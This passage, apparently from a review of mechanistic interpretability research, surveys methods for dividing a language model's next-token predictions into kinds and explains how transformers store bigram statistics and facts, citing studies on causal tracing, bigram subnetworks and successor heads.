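A researcher can also choose a few simple quantities and see how much of the model's behaviour they account for together. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used three: how common a word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it. They measured closeness of meaning with word vectors from a separate, simpler system, comparing the word's vector with the average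 vector of its context. They then fitted a linear regression,

ln p(word, from the model) ≈ β₀ + β₁ · unigram log-probability + β₂ · 5-gram log-probability + β₃ · similarity

to the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but the team also trained two other kinds. The regressions used about 78,000 words in English sentences, and the team checked the fit on another 39,000.

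The abstract reports that the three predictors explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions, but that figure comes from early in training. R² peaked at between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model, when word frequency had its strongest influence. For Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, the dates from Wang, Mallinar and colleagues would put this somewhere in the first 0.2% of training. The fit then fell sharply as the models came to rely less on frequency and more on the preceding words. It levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and fell furthest in the largest Pythia models. R² never dropped below 0.5, so up to half the variance in the largest models remained unexplained at the end of training. The largest models were also improving on standard benchmarks as the fit declined, which suggests that the unexplained part includes much of what makes them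 useful.

Even a perfect fit would not show that a model computes these three quantities. All three help predict the next word, so any good predictor will often agree with them, whatever it does internally. Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order for 4,000 steps. Mamba and RWKV carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention heads to retrieve it from earlier tokens. Even so, from step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from any two of the models correlated at 0.93 or higher. Since such different designs can produce almost the same predictions, the predictions alone cannot identify the mechanism. N-gram counts from a corpus that a model had not trained on also worked about as well as counts from its own training text, so the regression may be picking up general regularities of English rather than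 counts the model has stored.

The predictors also overlap, so how much each one seems to explain depends on how the researchers measure it. One version of the similarity measure correlated with word frequency at almost 0.7, and another at about 0.35. When each was used alone, the first seemed to predict the models' behaviour much better, but most of the difference disappeared once the regression included frequency.

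Each test sentence also stood alone and had no capital letters after the first word, so the sample includes few names and no earlier paragraphs to copy phrases from. Two important kinds of prediction are therefore nearly absent. The regression estimates the model's log-probability only for the word that actually occurred. Because it does not assign probabilities to the alternatives, it is not itself a language model, and we cannot convert its R² into a share of the loss.

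An older paper, *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024), measures agreement by whether the top choices match. It compares a transformer's predictions with those of large sets of rules built from n-gram statistics of the training text. The rules and the model had the same top choice for 79% of predictions on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the method selects the best rule for each token separately, so the percentages measure how often *some* rule fits. Knowing in advance which rule applies is harder. This measure also ignores probabilities. If the right token is the top choice of both, but a rule gives it a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.3, they count as agreeing even though their losses on that token differ by 1.1 nats.

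### From discrete skills to a smooth loss curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to sort predictions by which parts of the model produce them, which neither of the methods above takes into account. They began with a conjecture about why the loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though particular abilities often appear suddenly.

According to the conjecture, predicting text requires a long list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they name quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't. It learns the most frequently useful ones first, and the frequencies follow a power law. If k is a quantum's rank in order of usefulness, the probability that a random prediction needs it is

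pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Now suppose that every prediction needs exactly one quantum, with a loss of b if the model lacks it and a lower loss of a if the model has it. The average loss of a model that has learned the first n quanta is

L(n) = a · Σ pₖ (k ≤ n) + b · Σ pₖ (k > n) = a + (b − a) · Σ pₖ (k > n)

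For large n, an integral approximates the last sum. The integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α / α, so

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) · n^−α

Learning a new skill, or quantum, suddenly lowers the loss on the predictions that need it, but the average loss over all predictions follows a smooth power law. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta learned, n, is proportional to the model's size N, and the loss above the floor a falls as N^−α. If a model also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, rarer quanta require more text, and the exponent for data is smaller, at α/(α+1).

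The team confirmed that this can happen in an artificial task made of 500 separate problems, each about whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. They made the problems' frequencies follow a power law. Small networks learned individual problems abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. The team tested seven Pythia models, and across the six smaller ones the loss fell with size as a power law with exponent α = 0.083, but the largest did not fit the trend. At that exponent, doubling a model's size removes only about 5.6% of the loss above the floor. The same α implies an exponent of about 0.077 for the number of training steps, but the team measured between 0.037 and 0.06. When they tracked single tokens across model sizes, a few improved in one jump, but most improved at several sizes. Using terms from genetics, the team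 calls a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. The derivation assumes that all predictions are monogenic, but most of the real ones look polygenic.

### By the weights a prediction depends on

To find actual quanta, Michaud and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss separately for each prediction and compared the gradients. If two predictions rely on the same weights in the same way, their gradients should point in similar directions. The procedure had four steps.

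1. They took the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters outside the embedding and unembedding, and collected 10,000 tokens from the Pile on which its loss was below 0.1 nats. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying, which they identified by checking whether the same three tokens had already occurred in the text.
2. For each token, they computed the gradient with respect to the weights of the attention and MLP layers, and scaled it to length one.
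3. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients and turned it into a similarity score.
4. They ran spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network of similarities into groups, usually asking for 400 clusters.

Many but not all of the clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually in contexts where the model had a shared reason to predict it. Some were more abstract. In one, the model continued a numbered sequence, so the same rule gave different correct tokens in different cases.

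The theory also predicts how cluster size should fall with rank. If the clusters are quanta, a plot of log size against log rank should have a slope of about −1.08. The team measured −1.24 and estimated an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so they consider the result roughly compatible with the prediction. This is very weak support, because the same procedure gave about −1.1 on the artificial task, where they had set the true slope to −1.4. That error of 0.3 is larger than the 0.16 gap between the measured and predicted slopes. If the language model result has the same bias, the true slope is steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction.

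The first step of the procedure restricts the clusters to tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, which leaves out predictions that the model has only partly mastered. These low-loss tokens account for much of what the model has learned, since the model does more than 10 nats better than a uniform guess on each. But they contribute little to the model's remaining loss, which comes mostly from tokens with losses of several nats. The clusters also leave out copying, partly because it is so common and partly because the method grouped such tokens poorly in early experiments. Copying is among the best-understood abilities of language models, so this failure is a reason to doubt the method on other kinds of prediction.

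Clustering also puts every token in exactly one group, which again treats each token as monogenic. The team says this assumption is likely unrealistic. They present the clusters as examples of skills for later study and do not explain how the model carries them out. They think their riskiest assumption is probably that *everything* a model learns is discrete.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method that links predictions to named parts of the model. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the weights of Pythia-14M. For each attention head and each prediction, they measured how changes connected with that head correlated with changes in the loss on that prediction. These measurements, one per head, are called the prediction's susceptibilities. They then linked predictions with similar susceptibilities into a network and searched it for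 groups with many links inside and few to the rest.

From 780,000 predictions, they found 510 clusters that they could interpret. Some clusters separate different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk that means multiplication and one that marks emphasis in formatted text, or a decimal point and a full stop. About half the clusters matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in a slightly larger model, which is some evidence that these clusters are not just artifacts of one method. The predictions in the clusters also stayed grouped when the team measured them in models up to 100 times the size. Full stops at the end of ordinary sentences formed a visible group that matched none of the 510 clusters, so the list leaves out at least one very common kind of prediction. A cluster also shows only that certain heads respond alike to a set of predictions, not what those heads compute.

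### Later tests of the quantization model

The idea that abilities arrive in steps has since had a much larger test. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. For each token they fitted an S-shaped curve,

loss(s) ≈ final loss + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(s − τ))]

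where s is the progress of training and σ rises from zero to one. The size of the drop is Δ, λ sets how abrupt it is, and τ is the time at which it happens. Most tokens stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short interval and then stayed on a lower plateau. The same token dropped at about the same time in three runs with different random starting points. This helps with a worry that Michaud and colleagues had raised, that apparent jumps on single tokens might be noise.

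The team then replaced every token's curve with one average shape and kept only the learning times. This was enough to reconstruct how fast the average loss fell, whether they varied the number of steps, the amount of data or the size of the model. The number of tokens falls roughly as a power law as the learning time gets later. The team also made the loss fall 11% faster by giving more weight to training samples whose tokens were due to be learned.

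These results support the quantization model's claim that a smooth average can hide many local steps, but they do not show that the steps correspond to skills. The loss on two tokens can drop at the same time for unrelated reasons, and the fitted curve allows only one main drop per token, so it could hide smaller improvements from other skills. Grouping tokens by when they are learned may therefore be a useful record of training without separating them by mechanism.

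A power law in the loss is not evidence for quanta either, because other theories predict it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two properties of the text to predict how fast the loss falls with more data. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get farther apart. The other is how much the uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows, which is the average of the gains in the chain-rule identity. The formula has no adjustable parameters and does not require a list of discrete skills, and it closely matched the results of training two types of transformer on children's stories and Wikipedia text.

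Researchers still use the quantization model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) relies on it to argue that a more expressive architecture can learn more tasks with the same parameters and data, and lists the one-task-per-token assumption among its premises. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adapts it to training on limited text. Michaud and colleagues had treated model size and data as separate limits on the number of skills, but in this version the two limit it jointly, and repeating the same text does not supply new rare skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after the fact, that the results often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory treats skills as independent when some may build on others. The last objection matters most for dividing up predictions, because if doing sums in a word problem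 requires both reading the problem and adding the numbers, the answer doesn't belong in any single cluster.

### By likeness to a simpler task

If a researcher understands how a model performs a simple task, it would help to know which of the model's ordinary predictions work the same way. Sun and Toneva developed a score for this, called congruity, which compares two computations without requiring an explanation of either.

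The method starts from the parts of a model that have no effect on the behaviour in question. Changing those parts gives a new version that should still work in the same way. The researchers make such versions for both computations and check how similar their internal vectors are, meaning how well a linear transformation can turn one set into the other. If the two computations differ, a version should resemble its own original more closely than it resembles the other computation. If they are the same, either outcome should be equally likely. With two comparisons in each of n rounds, let s be the number of times a version is closer to its own original. Then

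congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If a version is always closer to its own original, s = 2n and the congruity is zero. If it is closer half the time, s = n and the congruity is one.

Sun and Toneva first tried the score on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and produced 100 versions of each. Four sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. The sorting programs had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the other two. The score can therefore separate broad approaches, and gives intermediate values to algorithms that are related but not identical.

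They then compared next-token prediction in GPT-2 with naming parts of speech from examples. In the simpler task, the model sees a list such as "tree: noun, run: verb, quick: adverb, fluffy:" and must answer "adjective". To find the heads responsible, they shuffled the labels in the examples and tested which heads' normal outputs restored the right answer. Ten heads in the early and middle layers stood out. For ordinary prediction, they took 100 sentences from a collection of web pages and sorted the next tokens into groups.

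| Next tokens | Congruity with naming parts of speech |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.48 |
| Articles and prepositions | No detectable difference from all tokens |
| Punctuation in general, opening brackets and quotation marks | Higher, by a small amount |
| Full stops, question marks and exclamation marks | Higher, by a moderate amount |
| Closing brackets and quotation marks | Higher, by a moderate amount |

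Sun and Toneva expected something like this, because ending a sentence requires information about whether its grammar is complete, while the choice between "a" and "the" often depends on meaning. The result for closing brackets fits less well. They suggest that a model can predict a closing bracket with a simple attention pattern that finds the opening one, and that pattern doesn't require information about parts of speech. The high score might then mean that both computations use shallow information from the same layers without sharing an algorithm.

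The score for all tokens, 0.48, is also hard to interpret. It is higher than the average among the sorting programs, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that GPT-2 predicts text in general by naming parts of speech. The differences between groups are more informative than the scores themselves, but they come from 100 sentences, one model and one simple task. Comparisons with several other tasks, including some with no plausible connection to grammar, would show whether predicting closing brackets resembles part-of-speech naming in particular or simple tasks in general.

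### Choosing a division

The four approaches can classify the same prediction differently. One example is the closing bracket in "the committee (which met in May)". If we reveal the context backwards, the prediction should improve most when we reach the opening bracket, five places back. The regression on simple predictors uses only the previous four words, so it would miss the opening bracket and either attribute the prediction to frequency or leave it unexplained. Clustering by gradients would probably group it with other closing brackets, and Sun and Toneva's comparison would place it among the predictions that resemble a grammatical task. Only the division by context shows where in the context the needed information is, but finding evidence of whether the model processes this bracket like others requires the methods that examine its internals.

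Much of the disagreement arises because the chain-rule identity and the regression split each prediction into contributions, whereas clusters and token groups assign each whole prediction to one kind. Splitting suits predictions that depend on several abilities at once, as most seem to. Sorting whole predictions is more convenient for tracing circuits because it yields a set of examples on which to run ablations, but it attributes each prediction to one ability when several may have contributed.

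The chain-rule identity is the natural starting point for explaining the loss, since its terms are in nats and add up exactly. It works best for the first few tokens of context, where counts are reliable. The regression is more useful for finding words it fails to fit. These words may reveal other abilities when the model gives them much more probability than their frequency, the preceding words and the topic would suggest. Gradient or susceptibility clusters are better for discovering kinds of prediction that nobody thought to list. A comparison with a simpler task makes sense only if someone has already explained that task well.

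Researchers can also look for predictions on which two models differ. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) combines a description of each word in its context with the probabilities that two models gave the word, then trains a sparse autoencoder on this data to find groups of words that one model predicts better. For example, models with 13 billion parameters did better than models with 7 billion on archaic spellings and informal dialogue. The method needs only probabilities from the two models being compared, so a researcher could also compare a model with a replacement model to find which kinds of prediction the replacement gets wrong. However, the descriptions come from a third model, so the groups partly reflect which words that model represents as similar.

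In any division, the number and boundaries of the kinds depend partly on settings such as the number of clusters or the length of the n-grams. A simple check is to change those settings and see which groups remain. A stricter test is to ablate parts of the model and look for a double dissociation on examples that the researcher did not use to form the groups. For instance, ablating one part might impair the prediction of closing brackets but not of numbered sequences, while ablating another part does the reverse.

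## Tracing predictions that rely on stored statistics and facts

A model can predict "Obama" after "Barack", or "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", only if it stored the connection in its weights during training, because the text doesn't contain the answer. Researchers can trace such predictions almost completely in very small models, but in large models they have only a partial account of how simple word statistics produce predictions and a rougher one of how facts do.

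### Models with no layers and one layer

The smallest possible language model has an embedding, an unembedding and nothing in between. Let tᵢ be the token at position i, written as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. If E is the embedding matrix and U the unembedding matrix, then

logits at i = tᵢ · E · U

The product E · U is a table with a row and a column for every token. The entry in row "Barack" and column "Obama" is the logit for "Obama" when the current token is "Barack". As Elhage and colleagues point out, a model that predicts from this table alone can at best reproduce the bigram frequencies, so the table should approximate their logarithms. It can't match them exactly because its entries cannot all vary independently. A table for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, but with a stream of 768 dimensions, E and U together hold only about 77 million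 numbers.

Adding one layer of attention heads, with no MLP layer, gives

logits at i = tᵢ · E · U + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ (tⱼ · E · OVʰ · U)

The first term is the same table as before, and Elhage and colleagues call it the direct path. Each head h adds one more term. The attention weights aʰᵢⱼ come from the head's QK matrix as before, with the tokens' embeddings as the stream vectors. The formula leaves out normalisation and the position vectors.

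Each head therefore amounts to two more tables of 2.5 billion entries. One, built from E and QK, gives how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token. The other, E · OV · U, gives how much each earlier token, if the head attends to it, raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. Together, the tables describe skip-trigrams, which are patterns of an earlier token, the current token and the next token, where any amount of text can separate the first from the other two. One example is "Israel … K" followed by "nes", as in "Knesset".

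The errors with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" mentioned earlier occur because the two tables share only the earlier token. For example, suppose a head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 whether the current token is "in" or "at", and its second table has an entry of 4 for both "mind" and "bay". The head then adds 2 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" in both contexts.

| Phrase | Direct path | Head | Total logit |
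|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in mind | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| keep … in bay | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| keep … at bay | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| keep … at mind | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The right word is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one, exactly as it would be without "keep". The head makes both words more likely than the rest of the vocabulary, but it doesn't favor the right one over the other. Increasing the entry for "mind" to 6 would improve "keep … in mind", but "at mind" would then tie with "at bay". Two heads could fix this if one attended to "keep" only from "in" and raised "mind", while the other attended to it only from "at" and raised "bay". A small model has too few heads to do this for every pair of idioms. Elhage and colleagues found many of these errors, and judge that the benefits to the model probably outweigh them.

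They also found that most heads in one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying, or raising the probability of a token that has already appeared. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did so. Copied tokens come from the text, but the tables still contain stored knowledge, because the heads copy a token only to places where it could plausibly come next. In models with a second attention layer, heads can use the output of heads in the first, which makes the more powerful copying of induction heads possible.

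A one-layer model can do slightly more than apply skip-trigrams, because a head's attention weights must add up to one, so attending to one token means attending less to others. Suppose a text contains only four sequences, A C Q T, A D Q F, B C Q F and B D Q T, and the model has to predict the last token. With skip-trigrams alone, the advantage of T over F would be the sum of a contribution from the first letter and one from the second. This sum would have to be positive for A C and B D but negative for A D and B C. That is impossible, because the sums for A C and B D add up to the same total as those for A D and B C. Two heads can solve the problem. When B is present, the first head attends to B and copies nothing. Otherwise it attends to the second letter, raising T for C and F for D. The second head does the same with A in place of B, and with T and F swapped.

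A head's behavior on a given text depends on which other tokens are present as well as on the entries in its tables, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding what it means to query a large database. How the model works is no longer a mystery, but it contains far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

### Bigrams in larger models

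MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, so a description of the attention heads alone leaves out most of a large model. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the weights in GPT-2 and Pythia models that are enough to produce bigram predictions. They kept the weights fixed and trained a mask, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each weight, to minimise

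loss(M) = cross-entropy(bigram frequencies, masked model) + λ · (average mask value)

The first term rewards the masked model for reproducing the bigram frequencies, and the second rewards it for using few weights. The mask values were gradually pushed towards 0 or 1 during training, so each weight was eventually either kept or set to zero. The mask did not cover the embedding, the unembedding or the normalisation.

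They judged the result by correlating the masked model's loss on each token with the loss under the bigram frequencies. The table covers the sparse subnetworks they analyzed in detail.

| Model | Correlation, full model | Correlation, subnetwork | Weights kept | Share of maskable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.690 | 0.953 | 7.2 million | 8.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.632 | 0.959 | 1.4 million | 0.17% |
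| GPT-2 Small | 0.624 | 0.952 | 0.9 million | 1.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.7 million | 0.10% |

Keeping more weights improves the correlation until it levels off at roughly 10 million weights, regardless of the model's size. The kept weights are most concentrated in the first MLP layer. In Pythia-1B, 82.1% of them are in MLP layers, and the rest are in attention layers.

When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram subnetwork, the loss rose sharply and the model wrote incoherent text that repeated one common token. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. They also trained a second mask to reproduce the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible. In Pythia-1B, this mask kept 0.93% of the weights, which included 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times as much as expected by chance.

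In a control experiment, they replaced every layer of Pythia-1B with random weights, kept only the trained embedding and unembedding, and searched again. With no penalty on the number of weights, the search found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, against 0.987 in the trained model. Choosing which of 800 million random weights to keep is evidently a powerful form of training, so finding a bigram subnetwork is poor evidence that pretraining stored bigram statistics in those particular weights. The ablation is better evidence that the weights matter, but it damaged more than bigram knowledge. The ablated model was reduced to repeating one word, whereas a model that had lost only its bigram knowledge could still use the rest of the context.

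A more general role for the bigram subnetworks would explain both results. In the full models, the first layer sharply changes the residual stream, from vectors that resemble the current token to vectors that resemble the next one, and the bigram subnetworks reproduce much of this change. If later layers depend on this change, removing it would damage every kind of prediction. Chang and Bergen note that their results would fit the idea that a model makes a bigram prediction in its early layers and then refines it, but they do not claim that this happens.

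The experiments also support Elhage and colleagues' finding that the direct path in larger models holds only part of the bigram table. When every maskable weight was set to zero, leaving only the embedding and unembedding, the correlation with bigram frequencies was 0.628 in Pythia-1B and 0.305 in Pythia-160M.

Bigram statistics also remain in the model long after its predictions have stopped matching them closely. Michaelov and colleagues found that, as training proceeds, a model's predictions correlate most strongly first with word frequencies, then with bigrams, then with longer n-grams. Chang and Bergen's subnetworks in Pythia-1B reproduced bigrams best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the model's own predictions had been closest to them. The bigram subnetworks were still present at the end of training, but less compact. With 500,000 weights, their estimated correlation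 with bigrams fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000, perhaps because the model had begun to use some of the same weights for other predictions.

An earlier study, *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), looked for n-gram statistics in single neurons of OPT, a family of models from Meta. OPT neurons output zero unless their input is positive, so each one is either on or off. The study called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was on at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 of these. Most responded to variants of a single word, such as "weather" and "Weather". No layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but each layer covered mostly different ones, so together they covered more than 10,000. The study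 also found similar neurons for sequences of two and three tokens.

To see what a detector does, Voita and colleagues multiplied its output vector by the unembedding matrix. The "weather" neuron raises the logits of "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and lowers those of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the detectors lower the logits of the tokens that activate them. This makes sense if the early layers have to replace information about the current token with a prediction of the next one. However, the detectors are a tiny fraction of the neurons in a model with more than 35,000 per layer, and the team did not remove any to see which predictions would get worse. Their method also relies on neurons that are strictly on or off, which many later models don't have.

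### Factual recall

Bigrams cannot complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", because "of" can precede any city. The model has to combine the subject, "Eiffel Tower", with the relation, "is in the city of", to produce the object, "Paris".

Meng and colleagues introduced the main method for tracing this, causal tracing, in 2022. It compares three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and researchers record its internal vectors.
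2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model no longer knows which building the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but put back one recorded vector, at one layer and one position.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If corruption lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.8 to 0.1, and restoring one MLP output brings it back to 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.4. Averaging the indirect effect over many facts shows where restoration helps most.

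In GPT models, it helped most in early to middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, "Tower". That position is a natural place to look because it is the first where the model has access to the full name. Geva and colleagues then proposed in 2023 that the model first adds attributes of the subject to the residual stream at this token. For the Eiffel Tower, these might include Paris, France and iron. In their account, summarised in *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026), the model later moves the attribute that fits the relation to the final position, where it makes the prediction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the weights of an MLP layer could supply the attributes by connecting features of the subject directly to associated features.

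According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), causal tracing made it possible to edit facts by changing the weights at the site it identified. A successful edit shows that those weights can control the answer, but they might do so even if the original fact were stored somewhere else.

Later studies tested whether the same account holds outside the GPT family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models, using 100 facts for each. Restoring early MLP outputs had a large effect in the GPT and LLaMA models, as expected. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, restoring the outputs of early attention layers also had a large effect. The team concluded that Qwen models store many of their facts in attention layers.

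A second test, applied to the layers where the effect of restoration was concentrated, gave a different result. It starts from a restored run but replaces the outputs of certain attention or MLP layers with their outputs from the corrupted run. If those layers carry the restored information onwards, this should remove much of the effect.

| Model | Effect lost with attention severed | Effect lost with MLPs severed |
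|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, MLP layers dominate in all four models, and by a wider margin in Qwen than in GPT-2. Choe and colleagues think the test underestimates attention, because information can take another route when one is blocked. They therefore ran a third test, in which they zeroed attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token over five consecutive layers and measured what share of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were close in meaning to words that often appear with the subject on Wikipedia. Zeroing early attention layers lowered this share in most Qwen models. But it also did so in LLaMA-3.2-3B, where restoring attention outputs had shown no clear effect, and results for one DeepSeek model were inconsistent. The measure counts any word related to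 the subject, so it doesn't test whether the model can still produce the one the question asks for.

Early attention could matter without storing any facts, since the model needs it to assemble the name. "Tower" alone does not identify the building, so an attention head has to bring "Eiffel" to that position before an MLP layer can add anything about it. Restoring the head's output would then restore the name, and the MLP layers would add the facts about the building. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. It applied causal tracing to four models, including Qwen and Dream, which started from Qwen's weights. Qwen and Dream both showed some effect from early attention, but in all four models the main early site was in the MLP layers at the last subject token. All four also had a later site in the attention layers at the answer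 position, which matches the step in which the model moves the attribute.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored whole groups of layers in LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Restoring only the early MLP layers gave a score of 0.917, close to the 0.967 for all MLP layers, while restoring only the late ones gave 0.207. The first attention layer and the next eight MLP layers together did as well as the entire early block, but neither did so alone. This is consistent with attention assembling the name and the MLP layers using it to retrieve the fact. The results also suggest that this kind of recall does not depend on training a model to predict text from left to right.

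For the later step, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) divides each attention head's output according to the token it came from. If t is the position where the model makes the prediction and s is the last token of the subject, the subject's total contribution through attention is

contribution of s = Σₕ aʰₜₛ (xₛ · OVʰ)

This isolates what the heads take from the subject from everything else they add at the same position.

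Not every fact seems to follow this route. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland, after giving it France and Paris as an example. They applied the unembedding to the residual stream at the final position after each layer to see which token it favoured. The top token was "Poland" in the middle layers and switched to "Warsaw" at layer 19. In this case, the model had moved the country itself to the final position and converted it to its capital there.

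The team then recorded the vector that the MLP layer had added at the switch. They inserted it in place of the last six MLP layers' outputs while the model read a meaningless list of words that repeated "China". This made "Beijing" a more likely prediction. Across other countries, the vector moved the right capital from about 10th place to about 3rd on average, and made it the top choice in 21.3% of cases. The vector cannot contain the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, since it also promotes "Beijing" when the text mentions China. It seems to encode the relation "capital of", while the pairing of each country with its capital depends on how the model represents their names. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. Merullo and colleagues also found that removing MLP layers did little harm when the prompt contained the answer, so the model can copy from the text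 without them.

Together, these studies locate factual recall in groups of layers and give the order of its steps, but each of those layers has millions of weights. Causal tracing doesn't identify which weights connect the Eiffel Tower to Paris, or what else those weights do.

### Successor heads

A model doesn't need to store every prediction separately if one rule covers many of them, as in Michaud and colleagues' cluster of numbered sequences. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identified attention heads that help make such predictions. A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday", "first" into "second" and "7" into "8".

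They found these heads by examining weights. For each head, they computed a table like the one for a one-layer model, but with the first MLP layer added:

token → E → first MLP layer → OV → U → logits

"Successor Heads" tests attention heads on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head passes on "Monday" if it gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day. A head that passes on more than half of the tokens counts as a successor head. Such heads exist in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but not in GPT-2 Large.

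The team studied one head in Pythia-1.4B in detail and found that the sequences share a representation of number. Using a sparse autoencoder on the first MLP layer's output, they found directions that correspond to the last digit of a number. The direction for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", but also in "second", "twelve" and "February". When they took the vector for "fifth", removed the direction for 5 and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months.

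Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed. The head tends to favour any number larger than the current one, and the digit directions do not reproduce this, so the head must also use other information. The head also continues sequences of days and letters, but the edits did not work on those, so last digits explain its behaviour on only some sequences.

Gould and colleagues also checked whether the model already predicted the next item before the head acted, by estimating its prediction from the residual stream after the first MLP layer. This prediction was the next item in the sequence less than 1% of the time. More often, it completed a common bigram, such as "Sunday morning". The head therefore adds information that the early layers do not supply.

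To learn what the head does in ordinary text, the team ran the model on 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average. They classified the predictions where the replacement increased the loss, and those where the head raised the correct token's logit more than any other head did.

| Kind of prediction | Share of the loss the head saves | Share of cases where it contributes most |
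|---|---|---|
| Next item in a sequence | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Copying an earlier token | 11.7% | negligible |
| Acronyms | 10.8% | 23.8% |
| A later item, but not the next | 10.5% | 18.9% |
| Other | 28.7% | 14.0% |

Less than half of the head's benefit comes from the rule it is named after. The acronyms are cases such as "Microsoft Test Manager (" followed by "MT", which have no obvious connection with counting. The percentages exclude every prediction that the head makes worse, and they give only shares of its benefit, not the size of that benefit in nats. We therefore can't use them to calculate how much of the model's loss the rule accounts for.

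The head seems to be the main source of this kind of prediction. In all 64 prompts with numbered lists, it contributed more to the right answer than any other head. The choice of ablation mattered only moderately. When the team also let the change affect later layers, sequences accounted for 27% to 30% of the loss saved. The share was about 6% when they measured only the effects that pass through later layers, so the head's contribution to counting goes mostly straight to the output.

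### Traced mechanisms and labelled components

Labels such as "weather neuron" or "successor head" associate a component with a kind of prediction. A traced mechanism also explains how particular input tokens lead to a particular change in the logits, so researchers can use it to predict the model's behavior in cases they did not use to find it, including its mistakes. For example, they can use the tables of a one-layer model to predict errors such as "keep … in bay".

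Finding information inside a model is not enough to explain a prediction. Acharya and colleagues trained linear probes on 16 models to read properties such as the last letter of a word. The probes could read the last letter at the word itself, even in a sentence that didn't ask about it, and about 70% of that signal was already in the token's embedding. When the prompt asked for the letter, a second signal appeared in late layers at the answer position, and it was stronger in larger models. At the word itself, the probes could not read word length any better than a simple baseline could infer it from the letters, but they could read it at the answer position when the prompt asked for it. The study separates stored information from information that appears only when the prompt asks for it, but the team says it does not identify the mechanism behind the late signal.

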